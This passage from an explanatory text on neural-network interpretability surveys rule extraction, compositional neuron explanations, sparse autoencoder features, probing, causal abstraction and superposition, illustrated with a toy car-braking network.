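With ten types of scene, the rules disagree with the network more than half the time, so even with perfect names they would not describe it well. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to the information lost when each kernel becomes a yes-or-no value. They reduced the rules to 65 conditions by retraining the network so that fewer kernels respond to each class, but the rules' agreement with the network rose only to 49%.

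A name passed the check if any one of its objects was visible in the kernel's active area, so longer names were more likely to pass. Larger margins improved the results, but the check covered only images that the rules classified correctly.

NeSyFOLD can use its rules to make predictions in place of the network's final layers. The rules describe exactly how this combined system makes predictions, but not how the original network did. *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) goes further with vision transformers, a type of image network that spreads its information widely instead of using kernels. It replaces the last step with a new layer, trained so that its units are nearly always close to 0 or 1, few are active at once, and images of the same class produce similar patterns. Accuracy was about 5% better than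 for an ordinary vision transformer, so readable rules don't have to reduce accuracy. But the training created these predicates, so they don't show what the ordinary model contained. The method also relies on NeSyFOLD's program to name them.

### Logical formulas for single units

A combination of words might fit a unit that no single word fits. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, search for the formula that best matches the places where a unit is active. They measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), which is 1 for a perfect match. IoU is the area where the unit is active and the formula is true, divided by the area where at least one of these holds.

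For the braking network's predicate h₁ ≥ 0.5, "close" and "fast" each have an IoU of 0.33. Combining them into "close and fast" raises the IoU to 0.5, although this still leaves out half of the cases in which the unit passes its threshold. "On a collision course" would have an IoU of 1, but the search can find it only if someone has put it in the vocabulary.

Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes. They counted a unit as active on the 0.5% of image locations where its activation was highest, and searched over formulas made from 1,105 labelled concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not". The average intersection over union (IoU) rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was likely anyway, because a longer formula has more ways to fit the same data.

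Even so, longer formulas could correct a misleading name. The best single concept for one unit was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula reached 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. The researchers inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while the rest responded to at least some unrelated things. They interpreted one meaningful formula, "cradle or bus or fire escape", as vertical rails. The dataset had no such label, so a person had to supply the name.

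Units that are easy to describe can be associated with higher or lower accuracy, depending on the model. In the scene network, units with higher IoU tended to be active when the network was more accurate (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas also examined a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, where the correlation was −0.60. Its easiest units to describe responded to crude cues, such as the word "man" appearing in the first sentence but not in the second.

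### Is the search to blame for the poor match?

One possible reason for the low IoU of 0.099 is that the beam search extends only the few best candidates at each step and so misses better formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that always finds the best formula of a given length. For each partial formula, it computes the highest IoU that any extension could reach, and discards the partial formula if another is guaranteed a higher IoU.

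On a dataset with overlapping concepts, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of units in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. But for those units, the best formulas were only slightly better, with the average IoU rising from 0.073 to 0.077, from 0.046 to 0.049 and from 0.039 to 0.041. Beam search's misses therefore can't explain the poor match, at least for the short formulas that people can read. Either the vocabulary lacks the right concepts or the units don't correspond to short combinations of concepts.

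The exact search corrected some misleading formulas. For one unit, beam search returned "ball pit or flower, and not dining room", which suggests that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no such pictures, so nothing supports this. The exact search returned "flower and not dining room, or ball pit", which has the same IoU but applies the exception only to flowers, where the data can test it.

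Another limitation is that these formulas describe only a unit's highest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) therefore divide a unit's activations into several ranges and find a formula for each. Unlike a hidden predicate with a single threshold, a unit can then have different descriptions when it is slightly active and when it is very active.

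La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, also address the fixed vocabulary. Users list any concepts they like, and a pretrained model marks where each one appears in the images. On a scene network, these markings worked about as well as human ones. For the highest of five activation ranges, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's markings and 0.070 with human ones. For the lowest range, the averages were 0.212 and 0.219. Using a model to mark the images saves a great deal of labour, but it doesn't make the strongest activations much easier to describe.

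Even a high IoU would not show how much the unit affects the output. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, considers this effect unclear because such formulas relate only the input to the unit. Measuring the effect requires intervening on the unit.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Many current researchers don't try to name the units themselves. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe why: networks store more concepts than they have units, so each concept spreads over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that tries to separate them. As *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, it turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of features h, and then tries to rebuild x from h:

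- h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Here W and b are weights and biases, and σ is an activation function, often ReLU. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second adds up the sizes of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

Each feature gives a hidden predicate, "this feature is above zero". Unlike h₁ in the braking network, the feature is a value the autoencoder computes from the original network's activations. The original network never computes it as a separate number, so a feature that is easy to name may not play a part in the network's computation.

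A language model usually writes the descriptions because there can be thousands of features. It takes passages of text that activate a feature and proposes what they have in common. Researchers disagree about how to grade these descriptions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that differences in their aims and experimental settings make it hard to judge how well the method works.

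Some scores use only passages that activate the feature. For *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o received the passages with the highest activations, described what they shared and returned a score. The researchers compared its judgements with human annotators' judgements. Such a score can show that the passages have something in common, but not that the feature stays inactive elsewhere. A feature that responds to every animal could be described as "dogs" if its strongest passages all mention dogs. A description can also be too broad. The grading instructions in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tell the judge to be strict with vague answers such as "things" or "important words".

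Including inactive passages provides a better test. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a judge sees four active and four inactive passages for each description. If r⁺ is the share of active passages that fit the description and r⁻ is the share of inactive passages that don't, the score is 2r⁺r⁻/(r⁺ + r⁻). A description like "text" fits everything, so r⁻ and the score are both 0. A description that fits all the active passages and half of the inactive ones scores 0.67. With so few passages, chance strongly affects the score, and a judge that tossed a coin for each passage would average about 0.43.

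The choice of passages can also distort a score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about structural shortcuts in the data for such tests. For instance, if active passages were always longer than inactive ones, a scorer could tell them apart regardless of the description.

### How well do the descriptions predict activation?

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with a version that lets massive activations, a few values far larger than the rest, bypass the autoencoder. One language model described each feature, and another used the description to predict whether the feature would be active on new passages. The measure is the AUROC, which is the same as the AUC in Pope and colleagues' persona tests, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages for the 100 most important features of Pythia-1.4B, a small language model.

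| Who describes and who predicts | Ordinary autoencoder | With bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen describes, Mistral predicts | 0.551 | 0.732 |
| Mistral describes, Qwen predicts | 0.669 | 0.743 |

With Qwen's descriptions, the ordinary features scored barely above chance, so a reader would have learned almost nothing from the descriptions about when those features are active. Swapping the two language models raised the score by 0.118, although the features stayed the same. A low score can therefore result from a poor description or a poor predictor, as well as from a feature that has no simple meaning.

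The bypass improved the scores considerably on Pythia-1.4B and also improved them on GPT-2, two other Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B. The scores rose only slightly on Gemma-2-9B, and they fell on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Even a score of 0.743 means the description puts about one in four pairs of passages in the wrong order. The inactive passages were random, which makes the task easier, because a description such as "animals" would separate passages about dogs from most random text even if the feature responds only to dogs. Pope and colleagues had the same problem with their descriptions of personas.

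Better descriptions also didn't mean more useful features. The same study trained simple classifiers on 20 features at a time to detect sentiment, news topics and emotions in text. Averaged over four such tasks, accuracy with and without the bypass differed by less than one percentage point for every model, including those whose descriptions had improved most.

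## How can one test whether the symbols match what the network computes?

Comparing a network's inputs with its outputs can't answer this question, because two networks can behave identically and still compute in different ways. The braking network provides an example. It adds its two hidden units, so we can call it the adding network. As we saw earlier, its output always equals the largest of four terms: 0, x₂ − x₁, x₁ + x₂ − 1 and 2x₂ − 1. A second network, the comparing network, computes these terms and picks the largest:

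- a = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- c = ReLU(2x₂ − 1)
- m = b + ReLU(a − b), which is the larger of a and b
- y = c + ReLU(m − c), which is the larger of m and c

Units a and b are the same as h₁ and h₂ in the adding network, but c is new. It is at least 0.5 exactly when the speed is at least 0.75, so a threshold of 0.5 on c means "fast", while no threshold on any unit of the adding network does.

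Whether an input, output or joint predicate is true depends only on an input and its output. The two networks give the same output for every input, so every such predicate, and every statement built from them, has the same truth value for both. For example, "Whenever the car is fast, it brakes hard" is true of both networks, although only one has a unit for "fast". Using more predicates of these kinds or more test inputs would not distinguish the networks.

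### Does it help that Fanoos uses the weights?

In a passage contrasting Fanoos with methods that learn rules from data, Bayani and Mitsch claim that their descriptions necessarily reflect the mechanism. They object that a simpler model learned from samples isn't guaranteed to be faithful to the original. Fanoos avoids this problem by passing boxes through the weights. The adding and comparing networks have different weights, so Fanoos's replies about them can differ.

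For the box "close and fast", the computed braking force runs from 0.5 to 1.25 in the adding network and from 0.5 to 1.75 in the comparing network. The car never actually brakes with force 1.5 or more. If a user asks when it does, Fanoos with a stopping size of 0.25 correctly finds no situations for the adding network but describes some for the comparing network.

The comparing network does better when the question is whether a fast car brakes hard. Its output is c plus a number that is never negative, and c is at least 0.5 whenever the car is fast, so a single box is enough to prove that the car brakes hard. No number of boxes can prove this for the adding network.

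The unit for "fast" makes the proof possible, but a user who sees only the replies can't know that. A failed proof may mean that the statement is false or that the computed ranges are too wide. Any guarantee that Fanoos gives about one network also holds for another with the same input-output function, so the descriptions reflect that function but not the steps inside the network.

### Agreement and probes

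The weakest test compares a description's predictions with the network's outputs on new inputs, as the fidelity scores of rule extractors do. It can rule out a wrong description but can't identify the computation that produced the outputs. The rule "the car brakes hard exactly when it is fast" scores 93.75% on both networks.

Probes examine a network's internal values, and their results depend on where researchers attach them. Before the activation function, the adding network's two units hold the pre-activations z₁ = x₂ − x₁ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Their sum is 2x₂ − 1, so (z₁ + z₂ + 1)/2 is exactly the speed, x₂. A linear probe, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum, can therefore detect "fast" without error. It can't do this after the activation function, because a fast car and a slower one can then give the same activations. A car at distance 0.1 with speed 0.7 and one at distance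 0.15 with speed 0.75 both give 0.6 and 0, but only the second is fast.

The perfect score is weak evidence of what the network computes, because the two pre-activations are just the inputs in another form. A probe could recover "close" or "speed is at least 0.37" from them equally well.

A flexible probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with ELMo, an early language model. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

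| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The accuracies on real tags are almost identical, but the large probe also learned most of the random tags, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe memorise.

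*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but criticises the control task because it differs from real part-of-speech tagging in more than whether the tags mean anything. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model for that task just memorises each word's tag.

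Later researchers have designed controls for specific shortcuts they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B.

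*Understanding AI from the Inside* reasonably takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but high selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the property. For example, the adding network never computes whether the speed is at least 0.75, but the linear probe for "fast" would still be highly selective, because with only two weights and a bias it can't memorise random labels for a thousand inputs.

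### Changing a symbol inside the network

A stronger test changes something inside the network and checks whether the output changes as the symbolic description predicts. The theory of causal abstraction states exactly what must match. It treats both the network L and the symbolic model H as lists of variables, each computed from earlier ones. A function τ translates the network's state into symbols, and a function ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the symbolic model. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, H abstracts L if

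τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i. Here L_i is the network after the intervention, and "Run" gives the values of all the variables at the end of the computation. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the symbolic model. The condition holds if both routes lead to the same symbols.

This condition alone doesn't make a description useful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself. The condition also doesn't specify where in the network each symbol is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, does specify this by giving each symbol a separate set of network variables.

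We can use this stricter version to compare the two braking networks. The symbolic model has three symbols, "fast", "on a collision course" (speed exceeds distance by at least 0.5) and "high sum" (speed and distance add up to at least 1.5). It predicts hard braking if at least one is true, and this prediction is correct for every input. In the comparing network, the symbols correspond to c, a and b reaching 0.5, respectively.

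The usual experiment is activation patching, which this theory calls an interchange intervention. Researchers copy part of the network's internal state from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. Here both inputs have speed 0.7, but the base has distance 0.7 and the source has distance 0.3. We copy the first unit's value, h₁ in one network and a in the other.

| Run | h₁ or a | h₂ or b | c (comparing network only) | Adding network brakes | Comparing network brakes |
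|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Source | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Base with the first unit from the source | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

All three symbols are false for both inputs, so copying "on a collision course" from the source changes nothing in the symbolic model, which still predicts that the car won't brake hard. The comparing network matches this prediction, but the adding network makes the car brake hard. The intervention therefore distinguishes the two networks, which no behavioural test can do.

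The comparing network passes every test of this kind, because the largest of three numbers reaches 0.5 exactly when at least one of them does. A description of the adding network must keep the sizes of its activations. Leandro's graded formula "h₁ or h₂" does this by adding the two degrees of truth, so it correctly predicts 0.8.

One could object that the last row isn't a fair test of the comparing network. When a and b are both above zero, c is always their sum, so no input gives all three the value 0.4. The intervention shows how the network's parts interact, but in a state that never occurs in normal use.

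### An early test of written explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used both observation and intervention to test descriptions written by GPT-4. OpenAI researchers had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 units in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, and had scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the unit's activations. Huang's group sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

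To test the descriptions by observation, the researchers collected phrases that fitted each description and phrases that activated the unit it described. The units were active on 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the phrases that activated the units fitted the descriptions. One unit supposedly responded to days of the week, but it was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" and not on "Thursday".

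The original scores were unreliable because each was based on only ten passages, five of which strongly activated the unit. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error appears only if a passage contains "2001", which is unlikely in a small sample. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately testing phrases that the description covers.

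The intervention test used tasks whose answers depend on the concept. For example, a model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should continue with "2024". If a unit represents the year, copying its activation from a run with the year 2000 should change the answer to "2001". The researchers found no task in which changing a single unit had such an effect. They also changed groups of units at once, chosen by how well GPT-4's descriptions of the units matched the concept. On most tasks, these groups had no more effect than random ones. Groups chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words had a much larger effect.

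The concepts therefore did affect the model's answers, but the descriptions were of little use for locating them in the model. GPT-2 XL and GPT-4 are old, so the figures are weak evidence about the quality of current descriptions. But a unit can still respond to years without the model using it to work out the next year.

### Searching for directions

Huang and colleagues suspected that single units were the wrong place to look. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a common alternative, distributed alignment search, which looks for a symbol in a combination of units:

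1. Rotate the list of activations, so that each new coordinate is a weighted mixture of units.
2. Copy some of the new coordinates from a source run into a base run.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation to make the output match the symbolic model's prediction more often.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of matches on new pairs of inputs. The method has had some success with networks trained to compare relations. Given two pairs of objects, these networks decide whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two answers. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers could not find these intermediate answers in separate sets of units, but did find them after a rotation.

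A rotation can also find a symbol that isn't there. Suppose we test the adding network only at distances from 0.25 to 0.75, where the car brakes hard exactly when it is fast. Rotating the activations gives one coordinate proportional to h₁ + h₂ and another proportional to h₁ − h₂. If we label the first coordinate "fast" when h₁ + h₂ is at least 0.5, every intervention matches the rule "brake hard if fast", so the accuracy is 100%. But h₁ + h₂ is the braking force. At distance 0.1 and speed 0.7 the force is 0.6, so we would label a slow car "fast".

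The comparing network does worse on the same test, although it has a unit for "fast". With evenly spread inputs, copying c gives only 90.6% accuracy. If the base car is fast and the source car is slow, a or b can keep the braking force above 0.5 after c has dropped. The wrong alignment in the adding network therefore scores higher than the right one in the comparing network.

The forum post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* makes the same point with a program that takes two inputs and returns the first. If the tests use only inputs that are both 0 or both 1, a symbolic model in which the second input is the cause passes every test. When the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the model predicts 0 but the program returns 1. A commenter suggested adding the condition "both inputs are equal" to the explanation. The poster replied that this would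 make the predictions correct, but the explanation would still have the wrong cause.

Rotations can also produce impossible activations. For a base with distance 0.3 and speed 0.7 and a source with distance 0.5 and speed 0.3, copying h₁ + h₂ while keeping h₁ − h₂ gives h₁ = 0.2 and h₂ = −0.2, but a ReLU unit can never be negative. This does no harm in the adding network, where the output is the sum. In a larger network, a later unit that computes ReLU(−h₂) would output 0 on every real input but 0.2 here. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such routes hidden pathways and warns that they can undermine claims about how a network normally works.

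Researchers dispute how often this invalidates results. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that interventions on combinations of units can create "interpretability illusions". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) responds that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the earlier paper's definition. A researcher can at least check whether the altered activations resemble any that real inputs produce.

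### Checking every step

Interchange interventions usually compare only the final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose that a description should also match the network's intermediate states. They divide the network and the symbolic program into the same number of steps. One function translates activations into symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. The description must then pass four tests at every step, with an error rate of at most ε:

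| Test | What the symbolic program replaces | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | All steps so far | The symbols at this point |
| Component equivalence | This step only | The symbols at this point |
| Prefix replaceability | All steps so far, after which the network finishes | The final output |
| Component replaceability | This step only, after which the network finishes | The final output |

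Testing single steps isn't enough, because small errors can build up over several steps.

The researchers applied the tests to a small network built like a language model and trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a formula with ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and up to five variables. The network decides whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes all the clauses true. It was right 99.76% of the time.

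Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the network's first block gathers each clause into one place. In the second block, 34 units respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these units is active enough. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so checking them all is feasible.

They described the 34 units in two ways. The simpler version gives each unit a list of assignments and predicts that the unit is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which can also express that a unit becomes less active when a certain assignment satisfies the formula. The table gives upper limits on the error rates, with 95% confidence.

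| Description of the units | Intermediate state wrong | Final output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |

The simple lists match the network's answers better than the trees do but match its internal state worse, so judging the descriptions by their outputs would favor the one less faithful to the units. The error rates for the intermediate state are large partly because all 34 units have to match at once. If the errors were independent and evenly spread, the error rate per unit would be about 0.6% for the trees and 1.1% for the lists.

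The results also depend on the translation functions. The researchers counted a unit as active if its activation was above 0.5, but translated "active" back into the number 2. Without this amplification, replacing the network's steps with the symbolic ones changed up to 24.9% of answers for the trees and 13.5% for the lists. The symbol "active" leaves out how strongly a unit is active, which the rest of the network uses.

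In a second case, the result depended on what counted as a match. Earlier researchers had found that a network trained to add numbers modulo 113 does so with sines and cosines. This description failed on essentially every input when Palumbo and colleagues rounded the intermediate values to one decimal place, but it matched perfectly when they treated two states as equal if both had the same later effects. However, this definition turns a test of the internal state into another test of its effects, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the check on the network's internal behaviour.

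### Can any algorithm be matched to any network?

Rotations are a restricted kind of map between activations and symbols. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
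- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each layer still contains all the information about the input. A flexible enough map can use that information to compute any variable in the algorithm and store its value in separate coordinates. After an intervention changes those coordinates, the map can convert them into activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The map therefore computes the algorithm's variables, and the network only has to preserve the input information and be able to produce the answer.

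The conditions are plausible for many large networks but not for all. The adding network violates the second condition, because distances 0.2 and 0.5 both set its hidden units to zero at speed 0.1.

The researchers then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using small networks trained to compare two pairs. With rotations, the accuracy of the match with the natural algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which could suggest that the intermediate answers are no longer there. With non-linear maps, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

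The results for language models were more extreme. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm finds the order of the names and then picks one. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights. A perfect score on this test therefore doesn't show that a model uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

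The exception was an algorithm for the task of comparing pairs that stores the first object and later uses it to compute the answer. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small, since the information seems to be present in the network. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

### Replies to the triviality result

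One response is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also learn part of the task. Allowing only linear maps could also miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly, although they know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable that way.

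Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network, an idea borrowed from control tasks. If the accuracy is equally high there, as it was for the eight-layer map, the score provides no evidence about what the trained network learned. This check is useful for any type of map and doesn't require knowing in advance how a network represents its concepts.

Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. They advise researchers to use linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

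Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. They grant that a network may well implement every algorithm in a minimal sense, because some set of interventions would make it behave like that algorithm. However, they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do in new cases. If a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation, the algorithm predicts that the child will also succeed with arrows. They also cite evidence that finding a model's causal variables with linear maps helps predict how it will handle variations of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

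This reply gives researchers a reason to prefer some maps over others, but the test works only if the new cases can reveal a mistake. For the adding network, testing new speeds alone would never show that the label "fast" is false. A researcher would also have to test distances outside the original range, and nothing in the earlier results suggests doing so.

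## Why do human concepts and a network's computation fail to line up?

A word such as "close" may not match anything inside a network because the network stores several concepts in the same units, because its training never required the concept, or because the word is less precise than the quantity it describes. These causes need different remedies. Labelled examples can specify which concept a detector should learn, but they can't give each of three concepts its own unit in a network with only two units.

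### One unit, several concepts

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties of the input. The two hidden units of the braking network are a simple example. Before the activation function, a rise of 0.1 in speed raises both units by 0.1, while a rise of 0.1 in distance lowers the first by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. On a plot with one axis for each unit, speed and distance are therefore two directions at right angles, both at 45 degrees to the axes. The units mix the two properties only because of this 45-degree rotation, so a probe can recover speed from the units' sum and distance from their difference.

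Superposition is another explanation for such mixing. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, where a layer has one dimension per unit. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours stored in two units. Red is the pair (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), so the three directions are 120 degrees apart. To read off a colour, we multiply each number in the stored pair by the matching number in that colour's direction, add the two products and apply ReLU.

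| Colours present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one colour is present, the readings are perfect. Two colours together weaken each other's readings, and all three cancel out. The scheme is useful only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Sparsity is plausible for language, since a passage touches on only a few of the thousands of topics a model has to handle.

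In this scheme, a threshold on a single unit can't isolate every colour. Green and blue both set unit 1 to −0.5, so the best name for "unit 1 is below −0.25" is "green or blue". Rotating the axes would fix the braking network, but no rotation can give each of three colours its own axis in two dimensions. This is why sparse autoencoders produce more features than the network has units.

Toy experiments by Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition "definitely occurs in at least some situations", as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) puts it. The evidence is weaker for large language models, where *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls superposition a hypothesis because units can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature. Interpretable features from a sparse autoencoder don't prove that superposition occurs either, since the method can find such features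 without it. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from rotated axes or other causes.

Two findings should also make readers cautious about named features. When researchers examined the inputs that most activate a random direction, they found coherent patterns about as often as they did for a trained unit. Sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points during training scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

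### Right answers from wrong concepts

Some systems are designed to use named concepts. A neuro-symbolic predictor, for example, uses a neural network to detect concepts in the input and then applies fixed logical rules to them. Labelling every concept is expensive, so training usually relies on the final answers alone. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain how such a system can take a reasoning shortcut, getting the right answers from the wrong concepts.

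One of their examples is a car that must stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network's "pedestrian" detector responds to red lights and its "red light" detector responds to pedestrians. The last two columns are for a new rule for ambulances, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

| Scene | Correct action | Action with swapped concepts | Correct action in an emergency | Emergency action with swapped concepts |
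|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | go | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | stop | stop | stop | **go** |
| Red light only | stop | stop | go | **stop** |
| Both | stop | stop | stop | stop |

Under the original rule, the swap never causes an error, and neither do many other wrong assignments. The empty scene must trigger neither detector, but each of the other three scenes can trigger the first detector, the second or both. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments give the right action in every scene, and only one matches the names.

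The table already covers every combination of the two concepts, so more driving data can't reveal the swap. Further training doesn't help either, because a wrong assignment that produces only correct answers already has the best possible training score.

Other rules leave less freedom. Suppose a network must add two handwritten digits and is trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could classify 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. More data does help here. If the same classifier handles both digits, a pair of fours with the answer 8 can only be right if the network classifies 4 as 4.

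The simplest remedy is to label a few concepts directly. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a system sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and must decide whether they differ. A system that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) resolves such ambiguities with one labelled image for each digit.

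Without labels, a system could at least represent its uncertainty. For a picture of 0 followed by 1, the answer "different" supports "0, 1" and "1, 0" equally. But most neuro-symbolic predictors assign a probability to each digit separately. If each digit has a 50% chance of being 1, the two differ only half the time, although they are known to differ. Training therefore pushes the system to be certain of one reading, even though nothing in the data favours it. Van Krieken and colleagues avoid this by modelling the digits jointly. Such a system can show a user which concepts need labels, but it can't determine the right reading by itself.

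Reasoning shortcuts have appeared in many benchmarks, although Marconato and colleagues consider their frequency in real applications hard to estimate. They also matter for formal verification, because a proof that a car always stops for pedestrians gives little assurance if the "pedestrian" detector responds to red lights. An ordinary network is even less constrained than a neuro-symbolic predictor, because no rule governs its intermediate steps. Both the adding network and the comparing network would fit training data labeled only with braking forces, although only one of them has a unit for "fast".

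### Concepts that carry more than their names

Even a detector that is always right can mislead. Some networks must compute a score for each named concept and base their output only on those scores. Suppose one of them has a score for "close", which counts as "yes" from 0.5 upwards:

| | Slow car | Fast car |
|---|---|---|
| Not close | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Close | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The score is on the correct side of 0.5 in all four cases, so its accuracy is 100%. But it also carries information about the car's speed. If the next layer brakes hard whenever the score is at least 0.75, the car brakes hard only when it is both close and fast. An explanation that names only "close" would leave out the role of speed. Concept leakage is the term researchers use when a concept's score carries extra information like this. It can occur even when a network is trained on labelled concepts, and it cannot be found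 by checking the detector's accuracy.

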